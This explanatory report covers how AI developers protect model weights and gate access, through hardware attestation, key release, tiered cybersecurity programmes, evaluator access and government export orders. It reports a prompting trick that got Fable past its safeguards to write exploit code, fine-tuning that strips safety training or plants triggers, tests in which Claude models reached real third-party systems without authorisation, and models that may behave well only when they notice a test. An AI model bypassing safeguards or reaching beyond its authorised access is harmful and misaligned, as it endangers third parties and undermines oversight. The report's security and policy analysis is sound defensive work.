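Like a signature, a measurement doesn't show that the software is safe. Siddique points out that an approved program that can export weights can still do so after it passes the check. Serving software is large and changes often, and a debugging feature that writes memory to disk after a crash would be enough to expose the weights. The developer has to review each version before adding its measurement to the list, and remove the measurement if someone finds a security flaw. If a customer installs an urgent security update before the developer has approved it, the model will no longer start.

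#### What OPAQUE has tested

OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 AI chip and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Two independent builds of its software kit also produced identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware runs suggest that the exchange works with real chips from several makers, but they don't measure how well it would withstand a host that tried to steal the weights.

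The public demonstration establishes less, because it runs the broker and the serving program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder instead of a key. In Siddique's own run, which used no model or isolated hardware, the broker released the placeholder to a program with the approved measurement and withheld it from one with a different measurement.

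The reference code comes with a test suite, and all 91 checks pass. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, the rules for a running program, and the lineage of models derived from the original. But Pogorelec notes that the suite uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of AI chips. The results therefore show that the reference code follows its own rules, but a developer still has to test the machine it plans to use.

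### Dividing the duties

Attestation moves trust from the host to whoever controls the broker and the approved list, so it matters who does these jobs. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference design for such deployments, assigns them to separate parties. These are the main ones:

| Party | What it controls | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, the contents of the virtual machine, the conditions for releasing the key | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or operational logs |
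| Customer who owns the data | Who may use the service, where answers go, what the service may log and keep | Readable weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | Machines, firmware, network, storage | Readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, checking of evidence, the key store | Administration of the host machines, by default |
| Supplier of the isolation software | Start-up code and attestation tools | Model keys in actual use, unless it also runs the release service |

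In NVIDIA's design, the model provider writes the conditions for releasing the key and the key-release authority applies them. The Weight Custody Manifest divides the roles similarly, but the builder and the key-release service must both sign the conditions. This stops the builder from quietly approving a new version that records the customer's prompts, provided the key-release service examines what it signs.

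The division between the host and the key broker is easy to lose in practice, because cloud companies both rent out machines and sell key storage, and buying both from one company is convenient. An administrator with power over both could approve a false measurement on one system and collect the weights on the other. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats its design doesn't stop. A developer that fears the host should therefore run the broker itself or hire a third party to run it, and require two people to approve any change to the list of measurements.

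NVIDIA says the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code, since they can agree on signed files, permitted network paths and logging rules. For sensitive uses, it says they may want more, such as an outside audit or a build process that anyone can repeat to confirm that the published code produces the measured program. Isolation protects the secrecy of the weights but doesn't keep the service running, because the operator can still turn off the power or refuse to start the virtual machine.

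### When somebody extracts the chip's own key

The broker accepts the evidence because it is signed with a secret key inside the processor. Anyone who extracts that key can sign a statement that an ordinary, unprotected computer is a confidential one. Because the signature is genuine, the broker can't detect that the statement is false.

Researchers have now extracted such keys several times. In October 2025 The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, which came weeks after two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap. The earlier two worked on servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail was the first to work on the current type, DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe the consequences:

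- They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.
- With those keys they passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads without any protection.
- They extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature that AMD had added against earlier attacks of this kind.
- The equipment cost under $1,000 second-hand. Earlier work had put the price of a comparable setup at about $170,000.

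The attack requires physical access to the machine and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system. These conditions keep out a hacker in another country but not the host, who already meets both.

Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will stop physical attacks. Intel has also indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to stay possible for the foreseeable future. If a data centre buys servers with these processors today, they will probably remain vulnerable for as long as it uses them.

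An attacker doesn't always need physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older generation of server processors. The attack extracted the root secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. AMD ties those keys to the firmware version, so updating the firmware changes them, but an attacker who has the root secret can compute the new keys too. The sensible response is therefore to stop accepting that generation of processors.

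For other processors, the usual response is to check where the machine is. Some users of confidential computing now ask for proof that a chip is in a known cloud company's building, or accept only individually listed chips. Either measure stops an attacker who signs false evidence with a key from a machine in his garage. But both require users to trust the operator, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary, and proof that a chip is in the host's building doesn't protect against the host.

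Isolated hardware is still worth having. It stops dishonest administrators who work remotely and hackers who have taken over the host's ordinary management systems. Both are much more common than a host that sends engineers to tamper with its own servers. A developer that also fears the host itself needs physical protection, such as sealed racks, cameras that the developer controls, and guards who don't work for the host. Many hosts will refuse some of these measures. If the weights are valuable enough, the developer should not use a host that refuses.

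### Withdrawing the key

The broker grants the key only temporarily. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the serving program must renew its permission at set intervals, and if it fails to, it must stop answering and erase the key. The developer can therefore cut off a customer who stops paying or a machine whose chips turn out to be vulnerable.

A shorter renewal interval makes withdrawal faster but leaves the model more vulnerable to outages. If the program renews every 24 hours, a withdrawal takes effect after 12 hours on average and 24 at most. Hourly renewal cuts the average to 30 minutes, but the bank's model would then stop if the broker or the network connection to it failed for an hour. The program also needs a clock that the host can't turn back. Agentic AI Foundation adds that a change of state in the Python reference code can't show that a real machine has erased the key from its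 memory.

Withdrawal is a good way to end an honest customer's access but does little against theft, because it works only if the host's program complies. It doesn't affect a readable copy that the host has already made, and a host that has copied only the key can keep decrypting the file on its disk indefinitely. The developer can encrypt the next model with a new key, but this doesn't protect the old one.

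### Are a cloud partner's staff insiders?

In late 2025, a critic of Anthropic publicly argued that the company was breaking its own security policy by running Claude in other companies' data centres. The argument depended on the version of the policy that took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard.

In that version Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal weights, including corporate espionage teams. The critic reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft must hold copies of Claude in many ordinary data centres, since they sell it in many regions. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the entry records. The critic thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, which would mean Anthropic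 wasn't protected against a group it had named.

The critic didn't expect this to happen, and guessed about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The critic objected that Anthropic had made a specific promise and should either keep it or change it.

Anthropic's staff gave two different answers, one of which was that the promise didn't cover this case. The May 2025 version excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined by access to systems that process weights, and one employee read "insider" as anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies. The critic replied that nearly everyone takes the word to mean Anthropic's employees, and that the wider reading would exempt thousands of people instead of perhaps a hundred. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the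 weights.

The other answer was that Anthropic was keeping the promise. A senior member of its security staff said it applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, without exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. The employee who had defended the wide reading later said he had been thinking of people authorised to use the weights, and that partner staff who merely had access to the machines were among the attackers Anthropic protected against. He added that this was his impression and he didn't know all the details.

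The critic has the better case on the wording. The footnote that defines insiders is attached to the words "internal employees". A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment", which would make little sense if partners' staff were exempt. The literal definition of a sophisticated insider does fit a cloud technician, though, because it refers to access to systems, not permission to use the weights. Anthropic made its change by amending this one footnote, and the reason it gave concerned the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft, with no mention of executives at another company.

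It is harder to judge whether the weights were safe. Another participant cited Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon employees no way into customers' machines and which an outside security firm had examined without finding gaps. The critic replied that equipment rarely withstands someone who has unlimited time alone with it. TEE.fail supports that reply in general, but it concerned protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, so it doesn't show how well Amazon's system would hold up. The evidence that could settle the question is in security reports and contracts that Anthropic keeps confidential. Keeping them confidential is reasonable for security, but it means the public has to take the company's word. This mattered because, under the same policy, Anthropic would have had to restrict deployment if it couldn't show that it met the standard.

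Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026, so the disputed sentences no longer bind it. Anyone drafting a similar promise can avoid the same dispute by covering three groups at each host separately: people authorised to handle the weights, people who can reach the machines, and executives who can give orders to both. A developer that can't protect a model against the executives can say so, and many customers would accept that.

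### Giving the key to an oversight body

In the arrangements described so far, the developer sets the conditions for releasing the key, and the host must meet them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) discusses an arrangement called model locking, which would bind the developer as well. It is one part of a plan for halting dangerous training runs worldwide.

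AI chips would encrypt the weights during training. A secure processor attached to each chip would control what goes in and out, so that any piece of the model leaving the chip would be encrypted by default. Researchers could train and test the model on authorised chips but couldn't run it anywhere else. To release or transfer it, they would need a key from an oversight body, which might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. Governments would have to require such chips for high-risk training, and inspectors would visit to confirm that developers used them. If a locked model appeared in public without approval, everybody would know somebody had broken the rules.

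The lock is attractive because a thief who copied the files would get nothing usable, and a developer under commercial pressure couldn't rush a release. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that its main gap is that it doesn't stop developers from misusing the model on their own authorised chips. A developer could also get round the lock by distilling the model into an unlocked one, unless the rules covered distillation too.

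The secure hardware the plan needs doesn't exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the lock as highly resistant to tampering if it is backed by such hardware, and cite a 2024 estimate that developing it would take one to five years of research. TEE.fail casts doubt on whether the hardware would be secure enough. A developer that wanted to break the lock would have the chips in its own building for years and could spend far more than $1,000. The secure processor would have to withstand attacks by its owner, which Intel and AMD don't promise for their current products.

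A body that held the keys to every leading model would be an extraordinary target for spies. It could also abuse its position, for instance by delaying one country's models to help another's. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to authorise a release together. Mathematicians have a neat way to do this with any number of parties. To let any three of five holders recover a key *K*, draw a curve

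*y* = *K* + *ax* + *bx*²

with random *a* and *b*, and give each holder one point on it. Three points determine the curve and therefore *K*. With only two points, every value of *K* remains possible. (Real systems do the arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.)

Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of being compromised and, separately, a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to take part in a legitimate release. If the holders are independent, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

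| Rule | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that a legitimate release fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| All five of five | 0.00000001% | 41% |

Three of five is better than a single holder on both counts. Requiring all five gives every member a veto, which rival governments might demand and developers would hate. The figures are too favourable if the holders are states, because allies may act together and one spy agency may infiltrate several holders.

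## Letting outsiders use a model without holding it

Most people who use a leading model never need its weights. The developer can keep them on its own servers, or on those of a cloud company it trusts, and let outsiders send questions over the internet. This arrangement, called hosted access, gives customers the right to run the model but not to read or copy it.

Meta took a different approach with LLaMA, a language model it was still developing in February 2023. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave the model itself to researchers it had approved, and that the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Once the researchers had the file, Meta had no control over what happened to it.

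### What the developer keeps

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while hosting a model but not after publishing it: monitor use, limit requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model.

Most of these powers depend on knowing who the customer is, because otherwise a banned user can open another account. Monitoring also requires a person or program to read the logs and act on them. Updates are easier, because a developer that finds a flaw in its filters can fix it for every customer at once, while someone with a downloaded copy can ignore the new version. Revoking access stops future use, but the customer keeps the answers already received, which may be enough to train another model.

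Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples and then uses the altered model without receiving the file. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove the safety training from a closed model. Other researchers did the same to a published Llama model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. Hosting doesn't prevent this tampering, but a host can detect it and withdraw the altered model.

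### One model under two access rules

Any customer can use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the underlying model is the same. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas, and Anthropic relaxes some of them for approved Mythos users. The access rule is therefore in the software around the weights rather than in the weights themselves, and that software has to establish who is asking and apply the right filters.

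The filters have little effect on ordinary customers for some kinds of work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The filters affect security professionals much more, because the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work.

This split dates from June 2026. In April, Anthropic had withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and given it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In early June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. About a week later, it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos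 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the public filters can be crude. Blocking nearly everything that looks like hacking is much easier than telling a defender's question from an attacker's. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sent some risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Filters like these turn away many honest people, who then need another way to get access.

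Because both products use the same weights, Anthropic doesn't have to train and secure a second model. But a thief who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos, so the public product needs the same protection as the restricted one. The software that assigns the filters also needs careful protection, since a mistake in it could give an unvetted customer the restricted version without anyone accessing the weights.

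### A trusted access programme, step by step

A trusted access programme gives vetted users abilities that the public can't use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains one in unusual detail. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks to test a system's defences; writing exploits | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
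| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Most users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to make a program run an attacker's commands. Defenders write exploits to test whether a flaw is dangerous, and attackers write them to break in. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this dual use as the reason for restricting exploit writing.

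#### Eligibility and identity

Applicants describe their security work and prove who they are. An individual needs a physical passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. TechRadar reported that Anthropic introduced its ID checks with an outside company, Persona Identities, and that some users worried about what would happen to their data. The worry is reasonable, because security researchers' passports would interest many intelligence agencies.

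An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to come back under another name, but it reveals little about what the person will do. For Red Team Access, Anthropic therefore also wants evidence of past work. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

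- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry. A screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. These rules make fraud harder, but they also favour people who already have credentials. A talented newcomer can get Defense Access as an individual, but would have to join or found a firm for more access.

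#### What approval unlocks

Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity filters. The biology safeguards stay on, and some activities remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. If Anthropic approves the wrong person, that person therefore doesn't gain access to every dangerous ability.

Approving a company also doesn't give all its staff access to the model. On the larger business plans, an administrator must assign access to a particular group or workspace, and only people on the team named in the application may use the two higher tiers. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit on users. If a company exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. The penalty is harsh, but it gives the company a strong reason to keep its list of users short and up to date.

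Keeping the list of approved users short reduces the risk of a leak, as it does with a developer's own staff. If each user has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking access during a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 2.5% with 25 users, 7% with 75 and 86% with 2,000.

#### Contract terms

By default, a company may use the programme only to secure its own systems or for independent research into flaws in other people's systems. A firm that wants to work for clients needs separate approval for each service. Its staff may use Claude and give the client a finished report, but the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. This extends the logic of hosted access by one step, since the client benefits from the model without being able to direct it. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let the firm's customers prompt the model.

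The contract also has to settle who may share what the model finds. Glasswing originally had partners keep their findings within their own organisations. US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic changed the policy in May. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners may now tell other security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, if they follow the norms of responsible disclosure. The original restriction had protected secrecy at the expense of the programme's purpose, because companies outside the programme that use the same flawed software need the warning just as much as partners do.

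#### Monitoring and expiry

Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. Some customers with an existing exemption can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic retaining their data. The exemption protects their secrets, which may include unfixed flaws in their own products, but it limits what Anthropic can investigate afterwards. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data on infrastructure they control, while automated checks still run on it.

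For Defense Access, Anthropic has required companies to replace the secret keys their programs use to log in at least every seven days. Someone who steals a key at a random moment has, on average, three and a half days to use it. From December 15, 2026, the tier no longer allows long-lived keys at all. A company's approval has no stated end date, although Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees a breach of its policies. A fixed end date, perhaps after a year, would be safer, because a company can lose its certified testers or change owners without doing anything that looks like misuse.

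#### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI introduced its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Hurel and colleagues describe it as a vetting system that lets cybersecurity researchers use more permissive models. OpenAI placed fewer restrictions on GPT-5.5 for verified users who showed certain signs of trustworthiness, whereas Anthropic selected the first users of Mythos itself. Anthropic's programme has since become more like OpenAI's, because security teams and individuals can now apply.

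OpenAI has also offered a specialised version called GPT-5.5 Cyber. If a permissive version has its own weights, the developer has another file to guard, and a thief who took it might not need to remove any trained refusals. If only the filters differ, as with Fable and Mythos, there is no extra file, but the filters have to work.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports security researchers' complaints that they don't know what kind of access developers have given them. This can spoil their work, because when a model fails to find a flaw, they need to know whether it lacked the ability or a filter intervened.

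### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using it since the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* relays Bloomberg's report and Anthropic's response. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and that it had no evidence the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor's environment.

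Anthropic's statement confirms the investigation but not how the group got in. The following details rest on Bloomberg's reporting:

- The group communicated in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members collected information about unreleased models.
- Somebody who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors was involved.
- The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones.
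- Members used the model regularly, and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group knew the pattern from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but much weaker evidence of what else the members had done with it. For that, Bloomberg presumably had to rely largely on their own account.

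Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* described the investigation as ongoing, and the vendor's name was not public at the time. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the investigation's outcome since.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the system failed to restrict use of the model to approved people. A server should check on every request whether the person may run that specific model, and refuse anyone who may not, even if they have the correct address. The server may have accepted anyone who came through the vendor's environment, or the vendor's account may have had rights to more models than its work required. The public evidence doesn't settle which. In either case, the remedy is to give each contractor employee a separate account with a list of permitted models, and to leave a new model off every list until someone adds it.

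Monitoring also seems to have failed, since the group reportedly used the model for two weeks. Strangers should stand out more on a model with about 50 approved organisations than on a public service, because its users are fairly predictable. But requests from a contractor that tests models may have looked like ordinary work.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak was "bound to happen" and that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A leak does become more likely as more people have access, but the reported route went through a contractor to Anthropic, whom a cap on partners' staff wouldn't have covered. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in. That is possible, but the fact that hobbyists got in by guessing an address doesn't establish it.

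Nobody has reported that the group obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore still cut off the group's access once it found the route, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. The group would keep any exploits it had already obtained from the model.

### When outside testers need more than answers

Some outsiders can't do their work just by asking a model questions and reading its answers. An independent evaluator may need a version without filters to find out what the model could do for a criminal who got past them. The evaluator may also want to examine the model's internal calculations, because an answer can look harmless for reasons unrelated to safety.

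Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's answers and basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens, and may allow fine-tuning. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents. More access generally allows better tests, but there is no agreement on how much access a given test needs, and developers decide case by case.

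#### RUSI's matrix

To make these decisions more consistent, Hurel and colleagues published a matrix of access and risk in May 2026. They developed it with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of leading AI developers, through individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Google, which has a direct interest in how much access outside evaluators get, supported the project, although the paper includes a disclaimer that its views don't necessarily represent Google's.

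The paper's summary mentions six types of access and seven categories of risk. The matrix has eight rows, because it subdivides some types, and it adds a column for "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real-world harm. A rating is high if the access is a main route for the threat and an attack would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access helps considerably but isn't the main route, and low if the contribution is indirect or limited.

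These are the ratings for four of the eight types of access. A dash means that the matrix gives no rating.

| Risk | Asking questions | Reading internals | Changing internals | Seeing training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
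| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | – | High | – |

Hurel and colleagues consider the right to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can remove its safety training or hide a trigger for bad behaviour in it. Asking the model questions is among the least risky types of access overall, but it still carries a high risk of bypassed safeguards.

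The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. The matrix has a dash instead of a rating for access that outlasts a test if the evaluator could only read internals, yet a forgotten account that can read weights is surely more dangerous than one that can only query the model. In their discussion, Hurel and colleagues treat lingering access as a threat for every type of access. A developer that uses the matrix should therefore treat a dash as an open question.

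The paper also lists controls for every risk in the matrix except model manipulation, and assigns each to the developer or to both parties jointly, but none to the evaluator alone. The developer gets all the technical controls, such as isolated environments and credentials that expire automatically, which makes sense because it runs the systems. Most procedures and all the contractual terms are joint. But evaluators often keep transcripts on their own computers, where the developer can't protect them. A joint duty works better if the contract names one person on each side who must carry it out.

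#### A four-week test of internal activations

Suppose an outside firm wants to find out whether a model can tell when it is being tested. If it can, it may behave well in a test only because it has noticed the test. The firm's four testers ask for four weeks of access to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The figures and terms below are illustrative.

The request falls under "reading internals", where the matrix rates the risks of theft and accidental exposure as high. But that row covers weights as well as activations, and the theft rating reflects the danger that someone copies the weights. The firm doesn't need the weights, so the developer can reduce the risk by offering grey-box access to the activations of a few layers.

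Activations still need protection, because someone who recorded a layer's inputs and outputs for enough text could train a copy of that layer. The developer might make this harder by offering five layers that are far apart. If each layer outputs 8,000 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, a test with 2 million tokens produces 160 gigabytes of activations. The firm's results are much smaller. If they consist of one two-byte score per token, estimating whether the model has recognised the test, they total 4 megabytes.

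The firm can therefore run its analysis inside the developer's systems and take out only scores and charts, with a limit of perhaps 100 megabytes for the whole project. That leaves room for the results but is less than a thousandth of the activations. The rest of the arrangement follows the project's calendar:

1. **Before the test:** the developer vets the four testers and gives each a separate account with a physical security key. The contract sets rules for storing transcripts, reporting accidents and disclosing dangerous findings. It also protects the testers from legal action over research in good faith.
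2. **During the four weeks:** the system logs each session and holds back any export above the limit until both sides have reviewed it.
3. **On day 28:** all four accounts expire automatically. If the testers need another week, the developer has to approve it as a new request.
4. **Afterwards:** the firm deletes its copies of sensitive data, and both sides check that no account, key or shared folder still works.

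The developer and the testers need to negotiate log access and deletion, because security conflicts with independence. If the developer can read everything the testers do, it could learn their questions and train the model to pass. The developer could let only its security team read the session logs, and bar that team from passing them to the people who train the model. If the testing firm deletes its evidence, nobody can check a disputed finding afterward. The developer could keep the evidence in a sealed archive that neither side can alter or open alone.

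#### When the test environment fails

Vetting and expiry dates don't prevent mistakes in how a partner sets up a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking ability in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. The same evaluation partner built all four and told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the open internet. The models ran without the released versions' cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard for such tests.

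Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a broader search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Anthropic could hardly have made either search without stored transcripts, which is a good reason to keep records of tests that run without safeguards.

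A developer would get little warning of this problem from the RUSI matrix, because Hurel and colleagues concentrate on what people might do to a model, or with it, and largely leave aside harm that a model causes through its own behaviour. Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it, so a test of hacking ability needs a network block outside the model's control, and somebody should check that the block works before the first run.

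### Is gatekeeping fair?

A developer that vets its users also decides who may defend themselves with its best tools. Axios sees a new centre of power in cybersecurity, where competitive advantage now depends partly on access to models as well as on talent and data. A testing firm that Anthropic turns down may lose clients to one that it accepts. Anthropic also competes in this market. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product for business customers that uses Mythos to scan their code for flaws. Some security firms therefore have to apply to a company that sells a rival service for access to its model.

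RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what someone refused access can do about it. Anthropic's programme does well on criteria, since applicants can read in advance what evidence each tier requires. It does less well on recourse. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but the published procedure includes no appeal to anyone outside the company, and Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

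Foreign defenders also have less assurance of access than American ones. All the outside organisations that Anthropic named as launch partners for Glasswing were American. The June expansion reached more than fifteen countries, but later that month a US government order cut foreign users off from the newest models overnight. Anthropic also reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a European firm that tests power grids needs a foreign government's goodwill to get it. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Nobody can revoke access to those, so strict limits on access to American models could leave the world with less control over dangerous abilities.

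The case for restricting access depends on how much the models help attackers. An attacker must find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. Anthropic says that its engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had complete, working exploits by morning. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls on governments to treat these abilities as an urgent national security risk. If people without training can get working exploits from a model, vetting its users denies that help to many potential attackers who lack the skill to write their own.

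Defenders have used their head start. Mozilla said in April that it had used the model to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 software flaws by October. We can't tell from that number how many flaws the partners repaired or how many were serious. We also can't tell from it whether secrecy helped, because defenders would have found many of the same flaws after a public release, though they would then have been racing attackers who had the same tool.

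People without access to a model still get some of the benefit. When Mozilla uses Mythos to fix flaws in Firefox, a hospital in Kenya gets the update too. Giving access to the maintainers of widely used software, wherever they live, is therefore more important than giving it to every organisation that runs the software. But the hospital may also depend on software written by a local company, which no Glasswing partner is likely to examine. Excluding foreign defenders does the most harm in the case of such local software.

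Toh and Jain would have regulators or an independent standards body run the tiers instead of developers. They would judge a system by its capability, its autonomy, its field, and its purpose and demonstrated safety, and assign it to the strictest tier that any of these indicates. Moving the decision outside the company would reduce the conflict of interest for a developer that competes with its applicants. It wouldn't necessarily help foreign applicants, because a national regulator may favour its own citizens even more than a company that wants foreign customers would. An international body might be fairer, but governments would have to accept its decisions.

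On present evidence, the danger from easy exploits justifies a gate, at least for the months in which defenders can use their lead, but not leaving every decision about that gate to the developer. Anthropic could let an outside panel hear appeals, and it could publish how many applicants it accepts and rejects from each country, without having to unlock anything for someone it considers dangerous. The case for the gate weakens as comparable open-weight models appear, because attackers can use those while defenders who obey the rules are still waiting for approval.

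## When a government sets the access rules

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

An order like this is the bluntest way for a government to control access to a model. A government can also ask a developer to cooperate voluntarily, set security requirements by law, or refuse to buy a model whose terms it dislikes.

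### The order and its end

At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access to AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no specific details of the security concern. Models not covered by the order stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

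Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular item, without first publishing a general rule. This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person in the world.

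The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could use such tricks to bypass the models' guardrails.

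Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. In its tests, less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable had found in the Amazon report, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones, because nobody yet knows how to make a model immune to such bypasses. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

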